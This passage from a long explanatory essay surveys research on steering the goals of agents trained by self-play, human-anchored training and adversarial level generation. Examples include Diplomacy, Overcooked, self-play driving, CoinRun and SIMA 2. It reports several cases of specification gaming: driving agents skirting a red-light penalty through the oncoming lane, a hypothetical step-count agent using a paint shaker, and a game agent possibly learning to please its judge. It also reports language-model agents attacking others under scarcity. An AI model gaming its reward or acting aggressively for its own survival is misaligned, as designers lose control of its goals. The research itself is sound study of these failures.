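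Nothing in the results suggests that the hiders built shelters for any reason other than to stay hidden, though someone who watched them halfway through training might have concluded that building shelters was their goal. A researcher could check by putting trained hiders in a world without seekers and seeing whether they still barricade themselves in. Baker and colleagues instead used their transfer tests to measure abilities. Hide-and-seek shows that designers who know the final objective may still fail to foresee the means agents will use to reach it, which is a problem whenever some of those means are harmful.

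### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

The theoretical guarantee no longer holds when people are partners instead of opponents, and a small invented game shows why. Two allies each have an army beside an enemy town, one to the east and one to the west. They must choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to attack or support. If either army attacks and the other supports it, they capture the town and each score 1. If both attack or both support, they each score 0.

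Let $p$ be the probability that a player's partner follows the "east attacks" convention. Following that convention earns $p$ on average, and following "west attacks" earns $1-p$. A player therefore does best by following whichever convention the partner follows more than half the time. If both players always follow the same convention, neither can gain by switching alone, so each convention is an equilibrium.

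Self-play starts from a random network. In one run, the early copies might favour "east attacks" 51% of the time, and in another run 49%. Training strengthens whichever convention is ahead until the agents always follow it, and every run ends with a perfect score. But if people always use "east attacks", about half of the finished agents will score 1 with a human partner and the rest will score 0. Both groups earn the same reward in training, so their training scores don't show which agents will fail with people. The agents that fail are useless as allies, even though their behaviour is aimed at capturing the town.

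Real games can have a vast number of such conventions. Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents that invented a way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player needs 18 to win and can rarely get them without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. If nobody wins outright, player $i$ scores

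$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centres that player $i$ holds. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any data from human games. They first tried the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where there is nobody to cooperate with. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

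In the seven-player game, DORA and SearchBot, a program built on human games, each did badly when a single copy played with six copies of the other. DORA averaged 11.0% among six SearchBots, but this wasn't simply because it was weak, since SearchBot averaged 1.1% among six DORAs.

The researchers trained DORA a second time with a different random seed. When one copy from one run played among six from the other, it averaged 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run it came from. Equally strong programs with compatible conventions should have averaged around 14.3%. The method and reward were the same in both runs, so the seed was apparently enough to change the conventions DORA learned. Two runs are too few to measure how much the results vary between seeds.

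### Keeping an agent close to human play

In their 2022 study, Bakhtin and colleagues tied the agent to human behaviour with a penalty. They first trained a network to imitate human players. This network, the anchor policy $\tau$, gives a probability for each action in each situation. Their agent then maximised

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\tau),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

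where $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $u$ is the reward it expects from the game. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the agent acts exactly as the anchor would and grows when it favours actions that people rarely take. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from human play. At $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary self-play, and at very large values it is imitation. Researchers call the approach human-regularized learning.

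In the game with two armies, suppose people follow "east attacks" 90% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The policy that maximises the formula is proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the average payoff of following convention $a$. Against a random partner, both conventions have the same average payoff, so only the penalty affects the choice, and the agent follows "east attacks" 90% of the time. Its partner is a copy and now does the same, so the agent's best policy is then to follow "east attacks" more than 99.99% of the time.

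If self-play has already settled on "west attacks", however, the gain from matching the partner outweighs the small penalty, and the agent keeps following "west attacks" more than 99.9% of the time. A weak pull toward human behaviour can determine which convention agents adopt, but it may not reverse one they have already adopted.

The resulting agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, trained with pulls of different strengths. The researchers tested them and two other programs in 200 games, 50 for each program. Each game had one program and six humans, all anonymous, and 62 people took part across all the games.

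| Program | Use of human games in training | Average score among other programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, and a source of candidate moves throughout self-play | 20% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Trained against imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker anchor throughout | 29% | 26% |
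| Diplodocus-High | Stronger anchor throughout | 28% | 27% |

Among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first and DORA 32nd. The scores against people have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points, so they don't show that Diplodocus beats the best humans or even BRBot, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose one of the two Diplodocus agents as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

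DNVI is the most interesting row for the question of control. It started with networks that imitated people, then trained by self-play with no anchor. It ended only two points above DORA and became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, so it had lost most of the influence of its human starting point. This bears on pretrained agents of the kind Oak Lab may build, and on language models that train by self-play after reading human text. Those systems may keep more of what they started with, because pretraining on the internet is a much broader foundation than imitating Diplomacy moves, but the Diplomacy result is a reason not to assume they will.

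### Varied partners instead of human data

Early results in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked were similar. Two players share a kitchen and have to prepare and serve soup without getting in each other's way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) found that self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained with that model. The gap was smaller with real people. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

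If adaptation is what matters, agents may be able to learn it without human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies of each from various points in training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all of them, including the less skilled early copies. With new human partners, this agent scored significantly higher than ordinary self-play agents and higher than agents trained with a model of human behaviour. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

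The two-army game suggests why this works. A population from several runs will contain some agents that follow "east attacks" and others that follow "west attacks". A new agent can't do well with all of them by always following one convention, so it has to watch its partner. Over ten rounds with a partner who never switches, an agent that guesses once and then copies the partner's convention averages 9.5 points, while an agent committed to one convention gets 10 or 0, depending on whether its partner follows the same one.

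Later work supports the idea that variety helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent called CoMeDi, which played Overcooked with 25 people. In one kitchen layout, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner, though the evidence for this comparison is thin (p = 0.045). In 2,349 of the 5,000 situations CoMeDi encountered, the play matched one of the known conventions with a probability above 50%, so a lot of human play didn't clearly fit any of them.

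Fictitious co-play has a more serious limit, because all the agents in its population are trained to maximize the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent ignores this, adds onions to the tomato soup and produces a worthless dish. It had trained with partners that made soup in different ways, but never with one that preferred a different soup. The paper therefore adds training partners with varied preferences, including preferences that lower the score. Someone has to choose those preferences, so designing the population requires a human decision that had seemed unnecessary.

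Bakhtin and colleagues added in 2022 that such human-free methods had succeeded only in simplified settings and hadn't yet competed with people in large collaborative games. Strouse's result comes from one such simplified setting, the small kitchen of Overcooked, but it still disproves the general claim that agents must learn from people to cooperate with them.

### Driving from reward alone

The strongest evidence that human data is unnecessary comes from driving, where an agent has to fit in with strangers who already have conventions. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one network of six million parameters controls them all. Together, the simulated agents covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

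Although the network was trained without examples of human driving, it beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving benchmarks, two of which use scenes recorded from real traffic. In 44,097 scenes from one of these benchmarks, it had 187 collisions, only five of which the researchers judged to be avoidable and its fault. It also scored 0.62 on a measure of how closely simulated driving resembles real driving, ahead of several systems trained to predict human drivers.

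In a long simulation, agents averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. This figure calls for more caution because all the other road users were the same network, set to put safety first. DORA also did well among copies of itself. The benchmark results are better evidence that Gigaflow can handle other kinds of traffic, although many of the cars in the benchmarks follow simple rules or a fixed path.

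Gigaflow used no demonstrations, but its designers wrote much about human driving into the reward. The reward has nine terms, including penalties for crossing a stop line at a red light, reversing and accelerating uncomfortably, and a bonus for keeping to the lane. The designers also varied the weights on these terms across agents, so that some drove cautiously and a few drove against the traffic, and each agent had to cope with all of these driving styles. This resembles fictitious co-play, except that the agents also differ in their rewards.

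The designers adjusted the training environment as well as the reward. The agents value early rewards more than later ones, so a long red light gives them a reason to run it. To prevent this, the designers kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, and the trained agents generalised to waiting at longer ones. This worked only because someone had foreseen or noticed the problem.

Scale doesn't seem to be enough without such design. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports training self-play drivers for 100 billion steps, some with a simple reward and some with one that also covered comfort and lane-keeping. The extra training didn't close the gap between how they drove among other self-play drivers and how they drove among rule-following cars. According to the paper, Gigaflow's varied reward weights solved this problem.

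### What a second team found in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system similar to Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and did much worse, scoring 29 and 30 out of 100 on one benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93, so this is not a close replication. But they checked in detail which traffic rules their agents had learned.

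The best example is giving way. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a line requiring its driver to give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road yielded. When the researchers hid the lines from the network, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars avoided collisions using a convention that had almost nothing to do with the law, so a human driver who expected the other car to obey the line could be in danger.

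The agents stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at crossings. When someone was already walking across, the agents usually drove behind the person, but in 15% of cases they cut in front. The reward had no term for how to treat pedestrians.

Some agents also gamed the specification. The simulator penalised them for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so they drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others came from a difference between the training rules and the benchmark's. Gigaflow's agents ran very few red lights, even though, as far as the researchers could tell, Gigaflow had modelled traffic lights and their penalty in much the same way.

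The reward did, however, give fairly precise control over the behaviour it specified. Each agent received a preferred distance from the centre of its lane and mostly kept to it. About a tenth of the agents had a very low penalty for collisions, and they were involved in 49% of the collisions between cars. If collisions had occurred between random pairs of cars, the figure would have been 19%.

Sisask and colleagues could add a penalty for driving around the red line. Giving way is harder, because they have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded. They suggest combining self-play with human data for such behaviour.

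### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested that combination while holding the reward fixed. Their agents get +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with nothing about lanes, lights or comfort. Some agents trained by self-play alone. For others, the researchers added a penalty for departing from an anchor that imitated human drivers:

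$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\parallel\pi)\big].$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$. Here $\tau$ and $\pi$ are in the reverse order from the Diplomacy formula, so this version mainly penalises an agent for neglecting actions people would take.

Both kinds of agent drove the equivalent of about 63 years in simulation. Both rarely failed when driving among copies of themselves. The agents without human data collided 1.0% of the time and left the road 0.2% of the time, while those with an anchor based on 30 minutes of human driving collided 0.2% of the time and left the road 0.5%. Among recorded human traffic in 10,000 new scenes, both kinds completed about 97% of their drives without colliding or leaving the road. But the agents without human data caused collisions in 2.1% of the scenes, compared with 0.7% for the anchored agents.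 Using more human data for the anchor made little difference, with rates of 0.6% for three hours and 0.8% for thirty. A system that relied on imitation, trained on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of the scenes.

The collisions were also milder. In a comparison of two agents, the share of collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The anchored agents kept larger gaps and cut in less, but the 30-minute version left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%.

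The biggest difference was in speed. Agents trained without human data finished in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored ones. They weren't told to hurry, but each step of delay reduced the value of the final reward by 1%, so arriving after 38 steps was worth about 30% more than arriving after 64. Designers usually treat this discount as a technical setting, but here it produced aggressive driving. The anchor made the agents give up some of that reward to drive more like people.

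The agents learned to drive well through self-play, while the human data influenced which skilled way of driving they adopted. On its own, the 30-minute anchor completed only 37% of its drives among recorded traffic. The researchers chose the human data carefully, using only recordings of Waymo's own expert drivers. They left out the surrounding traffic, partly because they couldn't vouch for how well those people drove. An anchor made from reckless drivers might influence the agents just as strongly toward reckless driving.

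The result has several limitations. The recorded cars can't react, so they sometimes drive into an agent that a real driver would have avoided. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored agents still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of them. Even the agents "without human data" started from recorded traffic positions and headed for recorded destinations. The scores come from the best of the trained agents, so they give little indication of how much results would vary across ordinary runs.

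*TerraZero* (2026) argues against such an anchor because the penalty keeps an agent close to recorded behaviour when self-play could explore beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) also avoids demonstrations, and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of choosing goals. By contrast, *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as the reference throughout self-play. Keeping the agent close to human driving is the purpose of the method when a developer wants other people to be able to predict the car, though it is a drawback when the aim is the best possible driver.

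*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned by self-play in simulation carries over to real-world observations after light adaptation of the vision system. Tests with replayed traffic can't establish whether such agents' conventions suit human drivers on an actual road.

### Reading what AlphaZero knows

Developers could tolerate an agent with unfamiliar strategies more easily if they could find out what it had learned. AlphaZero is a good test of whether they can, because nothing in its network comes from human chess games. In the match games that Silver and colleagues published, it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. Much of AlphaZero's strength must therefore lie in how its network evaluates a position.

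In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero that appear to go beyond what people know. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Human experts can therefore learn at least some of what a network learns without human examples.

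Four players is a small sample, and their success with some concepts doesn't show how many other concepts no human could learn. The grandmasters are also among the best chess players in the world, so an ordinary user might learn nothing from the same lesson. But the result is evidence against the idea that a system trained without human data must be impossible for people to understand.

It helps less with goals. A grandmaster studying a position can check their answer against AlphaZero's play, and the program's goal, winning, is already known. A developer who wanted to know whether a more general agent had come to value something unintended would have no such answer to check against.

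## Experiments on generated environments and self-chosen tasks

Developers may not need to inspect an agent's network to find its goals if they can train it in environments that reward only the intended goal. An agent that learns by playing learns from the levels it plays, so developers might be able to shape it by choosing those levels, much as they shape a chatbot by choosing its training text.

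In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and mostly ignored it, although the agent had only ever been rewarded for reaching the coin.

The reward was correct, but getting the coin and running to the right required the same moves in every training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

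The wrong goal turned up consistently across random seeds, but a designer who thought only about the reward would not have forecast it.

Sometimes it isn't clear what the right forecast would be. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training levels were consistent with either.

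A designer who suspects that the coin's position matters can move the coin. The harder problem is a coincidence that nobody has noticed.

### Regret and the hundredth level

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose having a program look for such levels. Let $\theta$ be a level, $\pi$ the agent's way of acting, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the total reward it can expect in that level under the designer's reward $R$, with later rewards counting for less. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best anyone could do there:

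$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A second reward function, $\tilde R$, describes a proxy goal, such as running to the right, that the agent is never trained on. In most levels, every behaviour that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so these levels cannot teach the agent that the proxy is wrong. In a revealing level, some behaviour that is optimal for the proxy scores more than $C$ below the optimum under the true reward $R$. Revealing levels make up a small share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a larger share $\beta$ of those the agent meets afterwards.

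Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in 100 mazes, and in 99 of them the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that seeks cheese earns 1 in every maze and averages 1.00, while a mouse that seeks the corner earns 0 in one maze and averages 0.99. Training never finds the exact best behaviour, and if it stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it can produce either mouse.

The corner-seeker's regret is 0 in 99 mazes and 1 in the hundredth. An adversary is a program that picks levels to make regret as large as possible, so it always picks the hundredth. The corner-seeker earns 0 there and the cheese-seeker earns 1, so training is likely to favor the cheese-seeker. If the mouse later moves to a building where 90 mazes in 100 have their cheese away from the corner, the corner-seeker's average reward drops to 0.10.

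Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both parts of this account. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training accepts any agent whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then some acceptable agent pursues the proxy and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return in deployment. Training accepts this agent because it does as well as possible in the ordinary levels and loses at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

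The second theorem concerns an agent trained to keep its worst-case regret low, an objective known as minimax regret:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\Lambda\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any mixture of levels. An agent that comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best return on every mixture, including whichever one it meets in deployment. This works because the agent can see which level it is in. One way of acting could therefore be the best in all of them at once, so the minimum is zero. In the mouse example, the guarantee is 0.98 in the new building instead of 0.10.

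The first theorem shows only that ordinary training may accept the wrong goal, but CoinRun provides evidence that it does. The second theorem assumes a perfect adversary, although its guarantee weakens only in proportion to the adversary's error. Hidden information is a more serious problem. If two levels look identical but need different actions, no agent can avoid regret in both. The adversary can then keep choosing those levels, and the agent has no incentive to improve in other levels where its regret is already lower.

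### How PAIRED estimates regret with two agents

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return in a level it has only just made, which it usually doesn't know. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, get around this by training a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, the adversary builds a level and two agents play it several times. The protagonist is the agent the developers want. The antagonist is there for comparison, and the estimate is

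$$\text{regret}\approx\max(\text{antagonist's returns})-\text{average}(\text{protagonist's returns}).$$

If the antagonist scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and the protagonist scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for raising this estimate and the protagonist for lowering it. As the protagonist masters the easy levels, the adversary has to build harder ones, so a curriculum appears without anyone designing it.

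Subtracting the protagonist's score from another agent's also keeps the levels solvable. An adversary that only minimised the protagonist's reward could wall off the target. In PAIRED, walling off the target leaves both agents with a score of zero, so the adversary gains nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the reward-minimising adversary in their own mazes. In most conditions, about 80% of the levels it kept were impossible, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator, and the agents didn't learn to do well even in ordinary levels.

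However, the protagonist and the antagonist can make the same mistake. If both head for the corner, their scores match and the estimated regret is zero, even in the hundredth maze. The antagonist is rewarded for finding the cheese, but it first has to reach it by chance. Dennis and colleagues designed PAIRED to make agents more capable in unfamiliar places, and an agent can become more capable without acquiring the right goal.

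### Mazes in which revealing levels become rarer

To test their theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. They varied the share of revealing levels from one in ten to one in 100,000, and also ran a version with none.

| Maze | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Revealing levels | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
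| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed generator. When the share was below the value in the last column, agents did well in common levels but pursued the proxy in revealing ones.

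The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. The first, a form of prioritized level replay, estimates the agent's regret in newly drawn levels, stores those with the highest estimates and trains on them. The second, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels and keeps the useful variants. In the main experiments, these changes could increase the number of revealing levels but couldn't turn a common level into a revealing one.

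Each method used one of two regret estimates. The practical one subtracts the agent's current score from the best score it has achieved in that level. The other, an oracle, instead uses the true best score, calculated from the map. For keys and chests, this meant checking 21,600 orders of collection, so nobody could do it for a realistic task.

When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels, all the regret-based methods trained agents to seek the cheese, while ordinary training produced agents that sought the corner. ACCEL with the oracle worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. With less advanced methods, agents pursued the proxy again as these distinguishing levels became rarer, because the adversary can't store a level it has never sampled.

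Some of this advantage could have come from extra computation, since the regret-based runs in the cheese mazes took about twice as long. But in the dish maze, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. More training helped most when one level in 1,000 was revealing, and helped little when revealing levels were rarer.

The researchers had also made the dish maze harder by listing the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to produce a clear case of an agent learning the wrong goal. When the input listed each position once, all the methods did fairly well, including ordinary training. The way a designer presents the world to an agent can apparently affect its goal as much as the levels do.

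Three kinds of failure remained. In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. High scores are rare in levels with only three chests, so the agent's best score so far was far below what was possible. The estimate therefore understated the agent's large regret in these levels, and the adversary chose others. Agents also still failed to get the cheese in some places in the maze. Finally, the main methods failed when the generator produced no revealing levels. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese still succeeded, because its changes could create those levels.

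This is some of the best evidence that choosing environments can replace choosing data. Choosing environments gives developers control over a goal without human examples and without having to guess which proxy the agent will learn. But the experiments used small mazes, and the researchers knew the proxy and could count the levels that revealed it.

### The reward has to be right in unusual levels

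The adversary calculates regret from the designer's reward, so the method makes an agent pursue that reward more reliably, whether or not it matches what the designer wanted. Byrnes's paint shaker example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the reward is the user's step count and the adversary can vary the household. It finds a day when the user is ill in bed and there is a paint shaker in the garage. An agent that lets the user sleep has high regret on that day, because strapping the tracker to the shaker would have recorded many steps. Training on that day repeatedly would teach the agent to use the shaker.

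Minimax regret narrows the gap between explicit incentives and agent incentives, but not the gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives, and it can make the consequences of that second gap worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they assume the reward is reliable in revealing levels, and that real reward functions may be wrong in those corner cases. Designers are least likely to have checked the reward in situations they didn't anticipate. People could at least use the adversary's choices to decide where to check, since a list of high-regret levels is much shorter than a list of all levels.

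An agent could also ask for help when it meets something new, which might work where no revealing level is available before deployment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent consult a supervisor, and its performance consistently improved. But when requests depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had gone wrong. Its internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so moving the coin gave the agent no reason to be unsure.

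That finding does not fully agree with the original study. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than they calculated it would if it could not see the coin. The coin may therefore have kept some influence on their agent, but any such influence was too weak to make the agent turn round.

### Scarcity and aggression under the same reward

An environment can also change how agents treat each other while the reward stays the same. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two learning agents in a game called Gathering. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

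The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a player hit by a beam stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and counted how often they fired the beam. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even agents that gave more weight to future rewards had no reason to fire.

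Scarcity therefore strongly affects behaviour, but its effects are hard to generalise to other games. The effect of network size also depended on the game. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival takes skill and picking apples doesn't. They were more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together, because teamwork was the difficult part.

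The aggression was not necessarily a goal either, since the agents may have been pursuing only apples in every setting and firing when it helped. Moving an agent trained in scarcity to a world full of apples would test this by showing whether it kept firing. Leibo and colleagues matched agents from scarce worlds against agents from abundant ones, but they did it to work out the payoffs.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to an answer. Three of the team had worked on Gathering, so this isn't an independent replication. In their game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch with no apples left stays bare for the rest of the round. At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 rounds they had become so good at harvesting that they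 destroyed the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

Then the agents discovered the beam. At first they fired it when apples were very scarce, but as training went on they fired it even as apples became more abundant. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because agents sitting out a penalty could not eat apples. With the beam disabled, the agents depleted the apples much faster. A designer who looked only at the harvest would have seen a success without noticing that the agents achieved it by constantly removing one another from the game.

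Later results from other games mostly support the finding that scarcity leads to conflict. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) describes a game called Survivor in which agents lose a little reward for killing another agent. With 230 agents, most ate and survived. With 630, those near the food rushed to it, and those too far away to see it formed groups and killed others. This supports the original finding with a different training method, but the researchers changed the number of agents instead of the amount of food, so crowding may explain part of the result.

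Scarcity doesn't always have this effect. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) modelled agents with no memory or ability to learn, and found that limited resources could let cooperators survive alongside cheats or even dominate. Other features of an environment can encourage exchange. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that foraged and periodically gathered around a campfire learned to trade and to interfere with other agents' trades.

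Agents built on different language models behave very differently under the same scarcity. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in half. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Adding one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%.

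The researchers take this as evidence of survival instincts learned from human text. The figures are consistent with only six trials per model. The two-agent test also had no matching version with plenty of food, so it can't show that scarcity caused the attacks. The effect of the extra sentence suggests that GPT-4o was responding to how the prompt described the situation. But these agents had no training in the game, so the differences between them must have come from their earlier training. A developer who used scarcity to shape a pretrained agent would be working against whatever it had already learned.

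### Agents that set their own tasks

People wrote the reward in all these experiments, but some agents choose what to be rewarded for. Researchers call them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", and Colas, Karch and colleagues surveyed them in 2022. These agents usually have a policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, which chooses an action $a$ given the situation $s$ and a target $g$, and a reward $r_g$ for reaching that target. The agent picks a target, tries to reach it, learns from the result and picks another. The literature calls $g$ a goal, but the agent may keep it for only one attempt, so it isn't a goal in the sense of something the agent consistently aims at.

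Imagine a robot arm that practises pushing a block to different places on a table. Over the past hour, its success rate has risen from 90% to 91% for nearby places and from 20% to 45% for places at medium distance, and has stayed at zero for the far edge. A common rule is to practise where progress is fastest, so the arm chooses medium distances. If this agent has a lasting aim, it is probably to learn quickly, and that aim comes from the rule the designer wrote. The designer also decided that a target is a position of the block. The arm can't set itself the task of tidying the table or hitting someone, because no value of the target $g$ stands for either. If an agent learned its own set of possible targets, the designer would lose control of that decision too.

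In XLand, a generator chooses the tasks during training, but the agent receives its goal as an input. A person can therefore give the trained agent a new goal expressed in the same set of relations. This would be an unusually convenient way to control the agent's goals, since it requires no further training.

Giving the agent its goal as an input works only if the agent has learned to pay attention to that input. If every training game that asked for a yellow ball had only one ball in it, the agent might learn to fetch any ball and ignore the colour, as the CoinRun agent ignored the coin. XLand's variety offers some protection. If the same room sometimes comes with the goal "see your opponent" and sometimes with "don't be seen", an agent that ignores the goal will fail about half the time, so these contrasting pairs reveal whether it follows the input. But even an agent that does so can't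 be asked to be considerate, because XLand's vocabulary has no way to express that goal.

If the robot arm follows learning progress, it could go on improving forever at pointless variations, such as pushing the block one centimetre further to the left. To avoid this, OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which of the learnable tasks are interesting. Nobody demonstrates the tasks or picks them one by one, but the model's judgments of what is interesting come from human writing. A follow-up, OMNI-EPIC, also uses a language model to write new environments as code.

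### SIMA 2 and the language model as judge

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) uses Gemini models to choose tasks and judge whether attempts succeed. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. One Gemini model sets a task based on the game, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts.

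The researchers tried this in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. They began with a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. At first the agent passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

Those scores came from the same judge that had guided the training, so SIMA 2 may have partly learned to make videos that Gemini scores highly. In a second test, after training with tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed human instructions much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour. This is more convincing, because an agent that had only learned to get high scores from Gemini would struggle to build a shelter. Practice in photorealistic city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates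 interactive worlds, also improved most of the agent's scores in natural landscapes, though Gemini was the judge there too.

The team describes SIMA 2 as learning in *ASKA* purely from experience it generated itself. That's true of its practice there, but almost every earlier stage used human data. The Gemini model it was built on learned from human text and images. Recordings of people playing games made up most of SIMA 2's own training data, and they were necessary, since the Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games without any training on gameplay. The researchers also adjusted the judge's scoring rubric until it agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

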